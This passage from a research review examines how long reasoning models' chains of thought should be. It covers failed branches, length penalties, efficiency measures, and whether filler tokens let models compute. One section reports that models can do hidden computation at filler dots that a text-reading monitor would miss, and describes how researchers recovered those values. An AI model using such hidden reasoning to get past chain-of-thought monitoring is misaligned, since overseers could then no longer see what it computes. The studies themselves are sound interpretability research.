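Only the failed-step fraction predicted correctness for every model on both sets of questions. For example, two traces might each have 20 steps and 8,000 tokens. In one, the model abandons a single approach after two steps, and in the other it abandons three approaches that took 12 steps in total. Their failed-step fractions are 10% and 60%, so the second trace is more likely to end in a wrong answer. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

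Feng and colleagues next generated 64 answers to each problem and used each measure to pick one. Picking the answer with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over picking at random. Picking the shortest answer helped most models, but not OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B. Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, which is too strong, because choosing among finished answers shows only that the measure is a good predictor. Failed steps may not cause the wrong answers, since a model that can't solve a problem abandons more approaches, just as it writes more text.

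Their last experiment is better evidence of a cause, because it changed the traces themselves. Feng and colleagues took 80 traces from R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B that had ended in wrong answers. They cut each trace off after a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. Then they did the same with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

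| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The text of a failed attempt apparently keeps misleading the model after it switches to another approach, so removing that text can improve the reasoning that follows.

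This is less certain for other traces, because all 240 had ended in wrong answers and so probably contained unusually harmful branches. In a trace that ended well, a failed branch may have ruled out a wrong approach. A failed branch also differs from circular reasoning and filler because it tries something new, even though it doesn't work. Feng and colleagues had another model find these branches and cut only those, whereas a penalty on total length doesn't distinguish failed branches from other reasoning.

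### Models trained to different lengths

Comparing different companies' models reveals little about whether shorter reasoning is more accurate. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Kimi K2 wrote the most tokens, but GPT-5 had the best accuracy at every level of difficulty. Shrivastava and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly five times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, with similar accuracy. These models differ in size, training data and much else, so a better model may just need fewer tokens.

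A fairer comparison starts from one model and trains copies of it to reason at different lengths. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* does this with three small models, using several length penalties at a range of strengths and keeping the rest of the training the same. In many tests, accuracy rose with average response length up to an intermediate length, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the copy trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

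The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for this pattern, using the 1.5B model distilled from R1. Heavily penalized copies processed fewer tokens in training, but they still did worse when every copy got the same amount of computing time. The token limit didn't explain why the longest responses failed either, since doubling it to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern.

The study also measured what it calls mode accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's most frequent answer is correct. In most settings this kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or started to fall. A small invented example shows how both can happen. Two versions of a model answer two problems ten times each:

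| Version | Problem A | Problem B | Single answers correct | Most frequent answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10 right | 3 right, 7 with the same wrong answer | 65% | 1 of 2 problems |
| Long reasoning | 6 right, 4 with different wrong answers | 4 right, 6 with different wrong answers | 50% | 2 of 2 problems |

The short version makes the same mistake on problem B most of the time. The long version avoids that mistake, but its answers vary more on both problems. The short version is therefore better for getting a single answer, while the long version is better for taking a vote among ten answers.

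The study measures scatter as the share of answers that differ from the most frequent one. In the example, this is 15% for the short version and 50% for the long one. Among the trained models, scatter was often lowest near the most accurate length and higher on either side. Copies with very short reasoning gave no consistent answer, while the answers from copies with very long reasoning varied around a most frequent answer that was increasingly likely to be right.

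Accuracy didn't peak on every test. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, it rose with length over the whole range for two of the models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The study suggests that even the longest responses were too short for these problems. On the other mathematics tests, the penalty saved tokens for Qwen3-1.7B but didn't improve its accuracy, since the unpenalized copy did about as well as the best penalized one, or slightly better.

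A length penalty is riskier while a model is still learning to reason. Yuan and colleagues' models, for example, collapsed under Kimi's length reward. The results are less clear for Qwen3-4B-Base, which also started without reasoning training. A moderate penalty raised its AIME 2024 score, but the copies with shorter responses did worse on AIME 2025. The harm therefore depends on the type of penalty, the difficulty of the problems and when the penalty starts.

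Ordinary reinforcement learning can also lengthen a model's reasoning on two kinds of task but improve its accuracy on only one. Shrivastava and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning before and after this training, which used only mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, its responses grew from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.4%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its responses grew from 10,300 to 13,900 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.7%.

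Even in mathematics, some of the added text was waste. On one geometry problem, the trained model calculated the area of the same triangle six times. Shrivastava and colleagues developed a method called GFPO, which samples more rollouts per problem and, in its simplest form, trains only on the shortest. When trained with a version that favored correct answers with few tokens, the model calculated the area once and gave the same answer. On LiveCodeBench, one GFPO model scored 59.2% with more than half of the added length removed. The method may not work everywhere. In the optimal-length study, two smaller models trained with GFPO gave longer responses than they did under ordinary training.

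Hassid and colleagues tested the effect of length through distillation, without a penalty. QwQ-32B wrote ten answers to each of 1,000 questions. The researchers made three training sets from these by keeping the shortest answer to each question, the longest, or a random one. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each set:

| Training set | Average accuracy in mathematics | Average tokens |
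|---|---|---|
| Shortest answers | 57.9% | 16,706 |
| Random answers | 56.3% | 17,729 |
| Longest answers | 56.0% | 18,094 |

Training on short answers helped a little. But a model's short answers are more often right, so the set of short answers probably also contained more correct solutions, which could explain a gain of this size.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers can also make one model reason for longer on the same problem, for example by adding the word "wait" when it is about to stop. Feng and colleagues note that early work with this technique reported better results, while later studies found that accuracy rises at first and then falls as the word is added more times.

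*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, and their accuracy declined little on an older collection of tasks that larger models do worse on than smaller ones. The researchers therefore designed five main tasks to provoke the effect, and found declines on them. They counted a drop in accuracy only if it was larger than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The results show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but because the tasks were built to provoke this, they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

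The effect may depend on how complex the task is. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. Raising the reasoning effort made no significant difference on two of the simpler question sets. It did harm elsewhere, which the paper attributes to high complexity.

A hard problem can also produce a short trace. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models reasoned for longer as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi got bigger, up to a point, then wrote less as their accuracy fell towards zero. Critics replied that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi could exceed the models' output limits. Those models are long out of date, but a short trace on a very hard problem can still mean that the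 model didn't do the necessary work.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) ask in *Boule or Baguette?* when writing out reasoning helps at all. They built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a formal proof that it is true or false. They trained some language models to write the proof before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict immediately. They then tested the models on statements that needed longer proofs than any in training.

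The title compares tasks to loaves of bread. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on "boule" tasks, which have a great variety of problems that each take relatively few steps. Immediate verdicts did better on "baguette" tasks, which have little variety and often need many steps. The largest gap, about 50 percentage points, came from a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about fitting pigeons into too few holes, whose proofs can be extremely long.

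According to the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a post by two of the researchers about the same work, long traces dilute the information needed for the right answer. Tong and colleagues are more careful in the paper. The dilution theory comes from a one-layer network on a much simpler task, deciding whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. When they doubled the network's width, it could learn chains twice as long if it answered immediately, but only about 40% longer if it wrote the chain out.

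Among the full-sized language models, those that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts than the others, but on the deep tasks they often failed to finish and so gave no verdict.

The models that came out 50 points ahead wrote no reasoning at all, so the gap doesn't show that short reasoning beats long reasoning. The models that wrote proofs had also learned them from fixed examples, whereas most current reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning. Tong and colleagues did compare a longer trace with a shorter one in the small network. One version listed every symbol in the chain, and the other stopped when it reached a symbol named in the question. The longer version did substantially better on symbols that were further apart than those in its training examples.

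## What do measures of reasoning efficiency show?

Researchers and developers often want one number that combines how much a model writes with how often it is right. Several measures are meant to provide one, but they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

In an invented example, model A solves 80 of 100 problems and writes 4,000 tokens on each, while model B solves 90 and writes 6,000 on each. The correct answer first appears after 2,000 tokens when A is right and after 4,500 when B is right. Each model has a counterpart without reasoning training. A's counterpart solves 60 problems and B's solves 30, both with 600 tokens per problem.

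| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | B |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 6,000 | A |
| Tokens per correct answer | 5,000 | about 6,700 | A |
| Accuracy with a limit of 5,000 tokens | 80% | 0% | A |
| Accuracy with a limit of 8,000 tokens | 80% | 90% | B |
| Share of tokens written when the correct answer first appears | 50% | 75% | B |
| Efficiency relative to the conventional counterpart | 20% | 30% | B |

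Tokens per answer ignores correctness altogether. A model that replied "7" to every problem would beat both A and B.

Tokens per correct answer is the average length divided by the accuracy. If model A uses 400,000 tokens on 100 problems and answers 80 correctly, and model B uses 600,000 on the same problems and answers 90 correctly, B's ten additional correct answers take 20,000 extra tokens each. Whether they justify the extra tokens depends on why A failed, which the averages don't show. A may have failed by chance and be able to solve 80% of its 20 failures on a second try. If something can tell which answers were wrong, retrying them would take 80,000 tokens and bring A to 96 correct answers, still at 5,000 tokens each. But if A can't solve those 20 problems however many tokens it uses, B solves at least ten problems that A never will.

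Accuracy at a fixed token budget depends on the size of the budget and on how the evaluator handles attempts that run out of tokens. In the table, an unfinished attempt counts as wrong, but an evaluator could instead make the model answer when it reaches the limit.

The share of tokens written before the first correct answer is close to the ratio that Huang and colleagues calculated from steps. B scores well on this measure because it stops soon after finding the answer, although it takes more than twice as long as A to find it. Like that ratio, the measure doesn't detect repetition before the answer.

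Some evaluations combine accuracy and length into one score. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues tested 53 models on 14 basic mathematics tasks and used an "Overthinking Score", the harmonic mean of accuracy and token efficiency. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A wordy model with an accuracy of 0.9 and an efficiency of 0.1 therefore scores 0.18, the same as a terse model with an accuracy of 0.1 and an efficiency of 0.9.

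### Efficiency relative to a conventional model

The last measure in the table comes from Fan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *CoThink*, a paper later renamed *The Price of a Second Thought*. They define token efficiency as accuracy divided by average tokens, then divide the reasoning model's token efficiency by that of a conventional model of the same size. A result of 100% means the two get equal accuracy per token. The reference model was Qwen2.5-Instruct, and all four models have 32 billion parameters:

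| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 96%, 309 tokens | 82%, 505 tokens | 16.7%, 1,077 tokens |
| DAPO | 98%, 510 tokens (efficiency 62%) | 67%, 2,025 tokens (20%) | 46.7%, 6,639 tokens (45%) |
| R1-Distill | 94.5%, 823 tokens (37%) | 94%, 3,199 tokens (18%) | 70%, 10,208 tokens (44%) |
| QwQ | 97.5%, 1,602 tokens (20%) | 98%, 3,933 tokens (15%) | 80%, 13,977 tokens (37%) |

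On MATH-500, DAPO ranks above R1-Distill in efficiency, although its accuracy is 27 percentage points lower and also below the conventional model's. On AIME, every reasoning model appears less than half as efficient as a model that solves only one problem in six.

Fan and colleagues treat the conventional model's token count as the effort a problem needs, and any tokens beyond that as potentially redundant. This is reasonable only when the conventional model gets the problem right. On AIME, both the conventional model and R1-Distill solved 5 of the 30 questions, R1-Distill alone solved 16, and neither solved the other 9. On the 16 questions that only R1-Distill solved, the conventional model's shorter response was wrong, so its length doesn't show how many tokens a solution needs.

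The measure would also put most reasoning models below 100% even if they wasted nothing. The conventional model already solves 96% of GSM8K, so a reasoning model that solved every problem would still score below 100% if it wrote more than about 4% more. Harder tests have diminishing returns. If accuracy grows with the square root of the number of tokens, nine times the tokens gives three times the accuracy and an efficiency of 33%. (The paper's approximation for this case has the wrong exponent. It would put a model that writes more above 100%, whereas all the measured values are below.)

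A simpler comparison in the same paper is better evidence of waste. On five AIME questions that all four models solved, the conventional model averaged 770 tokens, DAPO 3,610, R1-Distill 4,774 and QwQ 6,067. This comparison holds difficulty and correctness constant, but five questions that a conventional model can solve are not typical of AIME.

Averages can also be misleading when results differ widely between models and tests. In Fan and colleagues' own method, a conventional model drafts an outline for a reasoning model to follow. They report 22.3% fewer tokens, with accuracy changing by only 0.42% on average across nine combinations of model and test. But that average includes a rise from 67% to 91% for DAPO on MATH-500. The other eight combinations lost about 5% of their accuracy on average, and R1-Distill fell from 70% to 56.7% on AIME.

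### Correct steps that nobody needs

None of these measures assesses individual steps. Fu, Gu and colleagues, in *ReEfBench*, evaluate the reasoning process with formal logic to distinguish genuine reasoning from verbosity. Lee and Yu ask a narrower question, whether a correct step was needed.

They inserted more than 20,000 true but useless steps into GSM8K solutions and checked 120 samples by hand. The circular steps were valid in all 30 cases, while needless subdivisions failed in 4 of 30. They then ran several automatic graders on the solutions and counted the steps each one kept. A good grader should drop the inserted steps and keep most of the original ones:

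| Steps kept | ReasonEval 34B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | CAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 78% | 84% | 0% |
| Paraphrases | 73% | 89% | 2% |
| Needless subdivisions | 76% | 91% | 20% |
| Circular steps | 38% | 87% | 2% |
| Irrelevant remarks | 3% | 90% | 16% |
| Original steps | 91–96% | 95–96% | 48–58% |

ReasonEval scores redundancy separately but still keeps about three-quarters of the duplicates and paraphrases. The Qwen grader keeps circular steps almost as often as original ones.

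Lee and Yu's own method, CAID, measures how similar a step is to the previous step and to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. CAID then deletes the step, merges it with its neighbour or keeps it. A method that compares neighbouring steps can easily catch exact copies. Of the original steps that CAID flags, it marks nearly all for merging and only 1.5% for deletion.

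To test whether the flagged steps were necessary, Lee and Yu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a conventional model, write solutions to three sets of questions. They deleted or merged the flagged steps, removed the final answer, and had the model work out the answer again from what was left. If the missing text was necessary, accuracy should fall.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.0%, 215 tokens | 81.1%, 148 tokens |
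| StrategyQA (common sense) | 70.3%, 328 tokens | 69.9%, 154 tokens |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.7%, 278 tokens | 84.6%, 157 tokens |

Lee and Yu shortened solutions by 31% to 53% by merging low-progress steps, with little change in accuracy. Random deletion that saved a similar share of GSM8K tokens, 33%, cut accuracy to 66.7%. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points when Lee and Yu deleted the low-progress steps instead of merging them, so the other steps may still depend on a step that adds nothing new.

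These solutions were already short; a reasoning model might write ten times as much. Yet between a third and a half of the text in these short solutions could still be removed. A low token count is therefore weak evidence that a trace contains only necessary steps.

The test shows that a model reading the shortened solution can still reach the answer, perhaps by redoing the missing work itself, but not that the model could have found the solution without writing the removed steps. CAID also doesn't save any time, since the model has to write the full text before CAID can shorten it.

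### Finished by the deadline, or stopped at it

Accuracy at a fixed budget has a different problem, because it mixes answers from finished and unfinished runs. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separate the two in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. They stop each unfinished run after a set number of tokens, close its reasoning block and record the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. If a run has already finished, they keep its answer.

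On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right with no reasoning. Its accuracy was 60.0% when its reasoning was stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048, and 76.6% at 8,192, which was almost the same as when it was allowed to finish. So an unfinished chain of thought often contains enough for a correct answer.

Carlon and colleagues then told the model to reason concisely and to prioritize an early usable answer. Its median trace on these questions shrank from 1,083 tokens to 679. The effect at a limit of 512 tokens depends on what counts as success:

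| Result at 512 tokens | Ordinary prompt | Concise instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with the right answer | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Right answer, including forced answers from unfinished runs | 59.7% | 63.5% |

The instruction adds almost 14 points if an application gets nothing from an unfinished run, but fewer than four if the application can force an answer.

Some of the smaller gain came from better reasoning, not just from stopping sooner. In pairs where both runs were still unfinished at 512 tokens, the run with the concise instruction gave the right answer 2.7 percentage points more often. At 2,048 tokens, the difference was down to half a point, and that estimate is uncertain.

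A second prompt, which announced a token limit, shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. The median trace on MMLU-Pro stayed between 881 and 929 tokens as the announced limit rose from 512 to 16,384. The model's accuracy at any given stopping point barely changed. The 12% to 17% is a reduction in the geometric mean, which gives very long traces less weight than an ordinary average does, so it doesn't measure the saving in total tokens.

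Comparisons of effort settings can be misleading in the same way. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have low, medium and high settings. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run finish, then stopped a high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens. The lower setting was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate, but because the high-effort run was cut short, this doesn't show that shorter reasoning is better.

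Most of that advantage seems to come from the lower setting finishing within the token limit. At a common limit of 512 tokens, the largest part of the gap came from questions that the lower setting had finished and the high setting had not. There was no clear difference on questions that neither had finished. The high setting could be more accurate when it was allowed to finish.

The lower settings also often produced very confident wrong answers. Between 21% and 36% of their finished answers gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs. An accuracy score doesn't show this difference because it counts a near miss and a confident mistake the same way.

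Carlon and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report four things separately: how often a run finishes with the correct answer before the deadline, what it answers if stopped, how two methods compare while both are unfinished, and how much probability the model gives the correct answer. Their experiments cover two families of models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the sizes of the effects may differ for other models and tasks, but the case for reporting these measures separately doesn't depend on those sizes.

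### What the figures for deployed models include

Developers rarely publish anything this detailed. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The most specific figures come from GDPval v2, the company's internal test of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and generated 22% fewer output tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

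Tasks like these end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The 22% doesn't separate reasoning from the finished product, so shorter documents could account for some of it. OpenAI also says the new Astra's writing has "fewer generic takeaways and less filler", but this refers to what the user reads, not the chain of thought.

Many other figures are costs, which depend on prices as well as on tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises near-Astra intelligence at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price per token. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that, on a set of scientific tasks with all models at maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.47 per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 $23.21 and GPT-6 Astra $23.80. At a fifth of the price, Astra's tokens would have cost at most $4.76 per task. If those costs follow the list prices, Sol used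 more tokens than Astra and was cheaper only because of its lower price per token.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis also reports costs per task. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives these results, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
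| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

The new Astra costs 36% less per task than the old one. OpenAI had cut the price of its input and output by 20%, which alone would lower the cost per task from $6.24 to about $4.99. The remaining dollar of savings may come from fewer tokens, from a 60% cut in the price of cached input (text the model has already processed), or both. GPT-6.2 Sol's prices are exactly a quarter of the new Astra's, and its cost per task is also a quarter, to within a cent or so, so the two models appear to have used about the same amount of text overall.

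Effort settings also make comparisons harder. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* lists settings from low to maximum for GPT-6 Astra, but these names don't stand for a number of tokens, and developers don't share a scale. IBTimes UK notes that when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cost about 5% as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI was comparing Astra at "xhigh" with Fable at its maximum setting. A setting can also change how the work is organized. Raschka explains that the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as Max but speeds the work up with four subagents, so a shorter wait may not mean that the model wrote less.

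*OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), by the independent tester micjm, compares the reasoning tokens used by models and their opponents on the same real-world tasks, which removes differences in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used about as many as their opponents, while both GPT-6.2 models used far fewer. micjm's explanation, that OpenAI tuned the GPT-6.2 models to save money, is a guess based on the data.

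The new models use fewer tokens, but early testers still complained of unproductive loops and tasks abandoned too soon, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. The reports are anecdotes, and a "loop" in a long task may mean repeated actions rather than repeated sentences, but they are a reason not to take the lower token counts as a sign of less repetition.

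### Why the counts can't settle the question

Checking whether a model repeats itself less requires reading its reasoning, which outsiders can't do for many commercial models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the number of characters of reasoning that users could see with the number of tokens they paid for. Open models showed about 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for raw text. Gemini models showed about 1, and OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's showed about 0.3, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed 2.8. These are older models. At 0.3, a user who pays for 10,000 tokens sees about 3,000 characters instead of the roughly 30,000 in the raw text. A summary that short would probably leave out repetition even if the original had a lot of it.

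Tokens aren't a standard unit, either. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so Carlon and colleagues compare token positions only within a family. A trace of 30,000 characters has 10,000 tokens at 3 characters per token, but about 8,800 at 3.4. A developer that changed its tokenizer could therefore report a 12% reduction in tokens for exactly the same text.

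A count can also fall because the model has become more capable. A stronger model may choose a better method at the start, or write one step where a weaker model writes three, because it does some of the computation without writing it out. In the orange problem, a model that could calculate 4 × 12 − 9 this way might skip lines 3 and 4 but still write the repeated check in line 6. Its trace would be shorter, but a larger share of it would be repetition.

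## Can repetition and filler do useful work?

A language model runs its whole network once for every token, whatever the token is. In the orange problem, "Okay, let me think about this carefully" contains no useful information, but it takes about nine tokens, and the network could be computing 4 × 12 at each of them. The model can then use the results at later tokens through attention. Text that looks like waste might therefore improve the answer, and training a model to leave it out might make answers worse.

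This kind of help is limited because a token's tenth layer can use what earlier tokens computed in their ninth layer, but not what they computed in their twentieth. A row of dots therefore lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but doesn't allow a calculation that needs more successive steps than the network has layers. Writing out the steps does allow this, because a written result such as "48" becomes input to the model's first layer.

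### Dots in place of a chain of thought

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small networks on a puzzle called 3SUM. The network must decide whether a list of digit strings contains three whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. For the list 15, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first position and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second.

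A list of 12 strings contains 220 such trios, which is a lot to check at once. Dots let the network divide the work. It can use each dot to add one of the 66 pairs and then, in the next layer, to search for a third string that completes the pair. It can process all the dots in parallel because none depends on another's result. At the final token, it can check whether the search succeeded at any dot.

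The networks had 34 million parameters and only four layers. With lists of six strings, they learned the puzzle with or without dots. With 12 strings, they got 100% right with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the networks without dots trained for five times as long. On a second puzzle, networks with dots got 93.6% right, compared with 95.1% for a written chain of thought and 78.7% for an immediate answer.

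The networks needed special training to do this. Half of their training examples contained a written chain of thought that listed the pair sums as independent steps. When Pfau and colleagues trained networks on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. Accuracy also did not improve when the steps in the written examples depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. Ordinary text therefore seemed unlikely to teach a model to use filler, and commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from it.

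The paper also describes the limit in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A model that answers immediately can only solve problems in this class. Adding dots doesn't change that, though it probably lets the model solve more problems within the class. A model that writes a long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside it. For example, deciding whether a route connects two points in a network probably lies outside TC⁰, so dots shouldn't be enough for large networks.

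### Recent models use filler without special training

More recent models can benefit from filler that nobody trained them to use. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found this in models from Google and Anthropic. In his best-known result, Gemini 3 Pro had to answer questions that link three facts, without writing any reasoning. Adding 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised its accuracy from 18% to 34%, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

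Brauer and colleagues ran similar tests on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, so that they could also look inside them. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
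| Find a letter in a name (the last letter of the capital of Haryana) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Accuracy rose with the amount of filler, levelled off, and then fell when the filler became very long. On Mozart-type questions, DeepSeek V3 did best with 100 to 500 filler items. Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about ten points. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the filler to work on the question.

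The model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when Brauer and colleagues told it not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models were computing. This technique converts the hidden state at a middle layer into token probabilities, as if it were the last layer. On questions like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first number (74) tended to appear at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum (80) appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When a model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the correct sum didn't, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

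The researchers also automated the search for these hidden values, which a monitor that reads only the text would miss. A program collected the 50 strongest tokens across all the dots, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed the values from that list without seeing the question. For questions the models had answered correctly, Claude found the values in 82% to 94% of cases. It inferred some of them from context. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, Claude still named both true numbers in 28% to 39% of cases, presumably from other tokens such as the names of elements. In 35% to 85% of cases, the values were among the top two tokens and could be found without Claude's help.

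To test whether the model uses the values found at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied the network's stored results at 100 dots from one question into another that differed only in the fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses what it stores at the dots on these tasks.

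The work also seems to stay within the theoretical limit. In the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

### How much filler helps in general

The benefit varies widely between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on multi-step arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B did not improve significantly on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less reliable because the researchers couldn't insert filler into that model's answers themselves, so the attempts they scored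 may not be typical.

Filler can affect an answer in ways other than adding computation. On multiplication, using the digits of pi as filler made Qwen3-235B less accurate when the prompt had no worked examples and more accurate when it had ten. In one test without worked examples, filler still helped after Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, so those tokens can't have been computing anything about it. They suggest that the extra tokens may change how the model distributes its attention. Lists of animals or fruits brought Qwen3.5-397B close to 0% on multiplication because the model stopped giving short answers in the required format.

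The gains may also be specific to tasks like these. *Think Fast* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks where models had to answer without a chain of thought, and filler of any length had practically no effect.

All these experiments compare filler with no reasoning, and Baherwani and colleagues note that the gains are small compared with those from a written chain of thought. A reasoning model that writes 4,000 tokens already has thousands of positions for side calculations, so nine more at the start probably make little difference. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested filler inside an ordinary chain of thought.

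### Repeating the question, and returning to an idea

Repeating meaningful text seems to help a little more than adding dots. In *Think Fast*, repeating the question gave moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and Claude's Opus models. A likely reason is that a model reads from left to right, so it processes the first words of a question before it has seen the last ones. When it reads a second copy, it has already seen the whole question. A restatement such as line 2 of the orange trace could help in the same way, although the models in this experiment had no other reasoning to rely on.

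In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for repetition. They sorted the hidden states for each line of reasoning into 200 clusters and graphed each trace's route between them. A trace has a cycle if it returns to a cluster after visiting another. On AIME 2024, 93% of traces from the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a cycle, compared with 33% for the conventional model it came from. On GSM8K, the figures were 61% and 13%. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that cycles contribute to better reasoning.

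The evidence is only a correlation, and length could explain much of it. Reasoning models write more lines, which gives them more chances to return to a cluster. If each line landed in one of the 200 clusters at random, a trace of about 18 lines would have an even chance of containing a cycle. Neither the share of traces with a cycle nor the number of repeat visits adjusts for length.

A cycle also doesn't have to involve repetition. One cluster in the study contained multiplications and another additions, so a solution that multiplies, adds and then multiplies two new numbers would count as a cycle. The 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle in every AIME trace but was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter model. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's extra cycles came from switching between languages, which suggests that the number of cycles matters less than what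 happens in them.

### Self-questioning

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning models do when they reconsider by comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems. R1's traces were 34 percentage points more likely to pose a question and answer it, 21 points more likely to switch perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. These comparisons control for the problem and the length of the trace, which the cycle study did not do. Kim and colleagues call the pattern a "society of thought" because it resembles a debate between several people.

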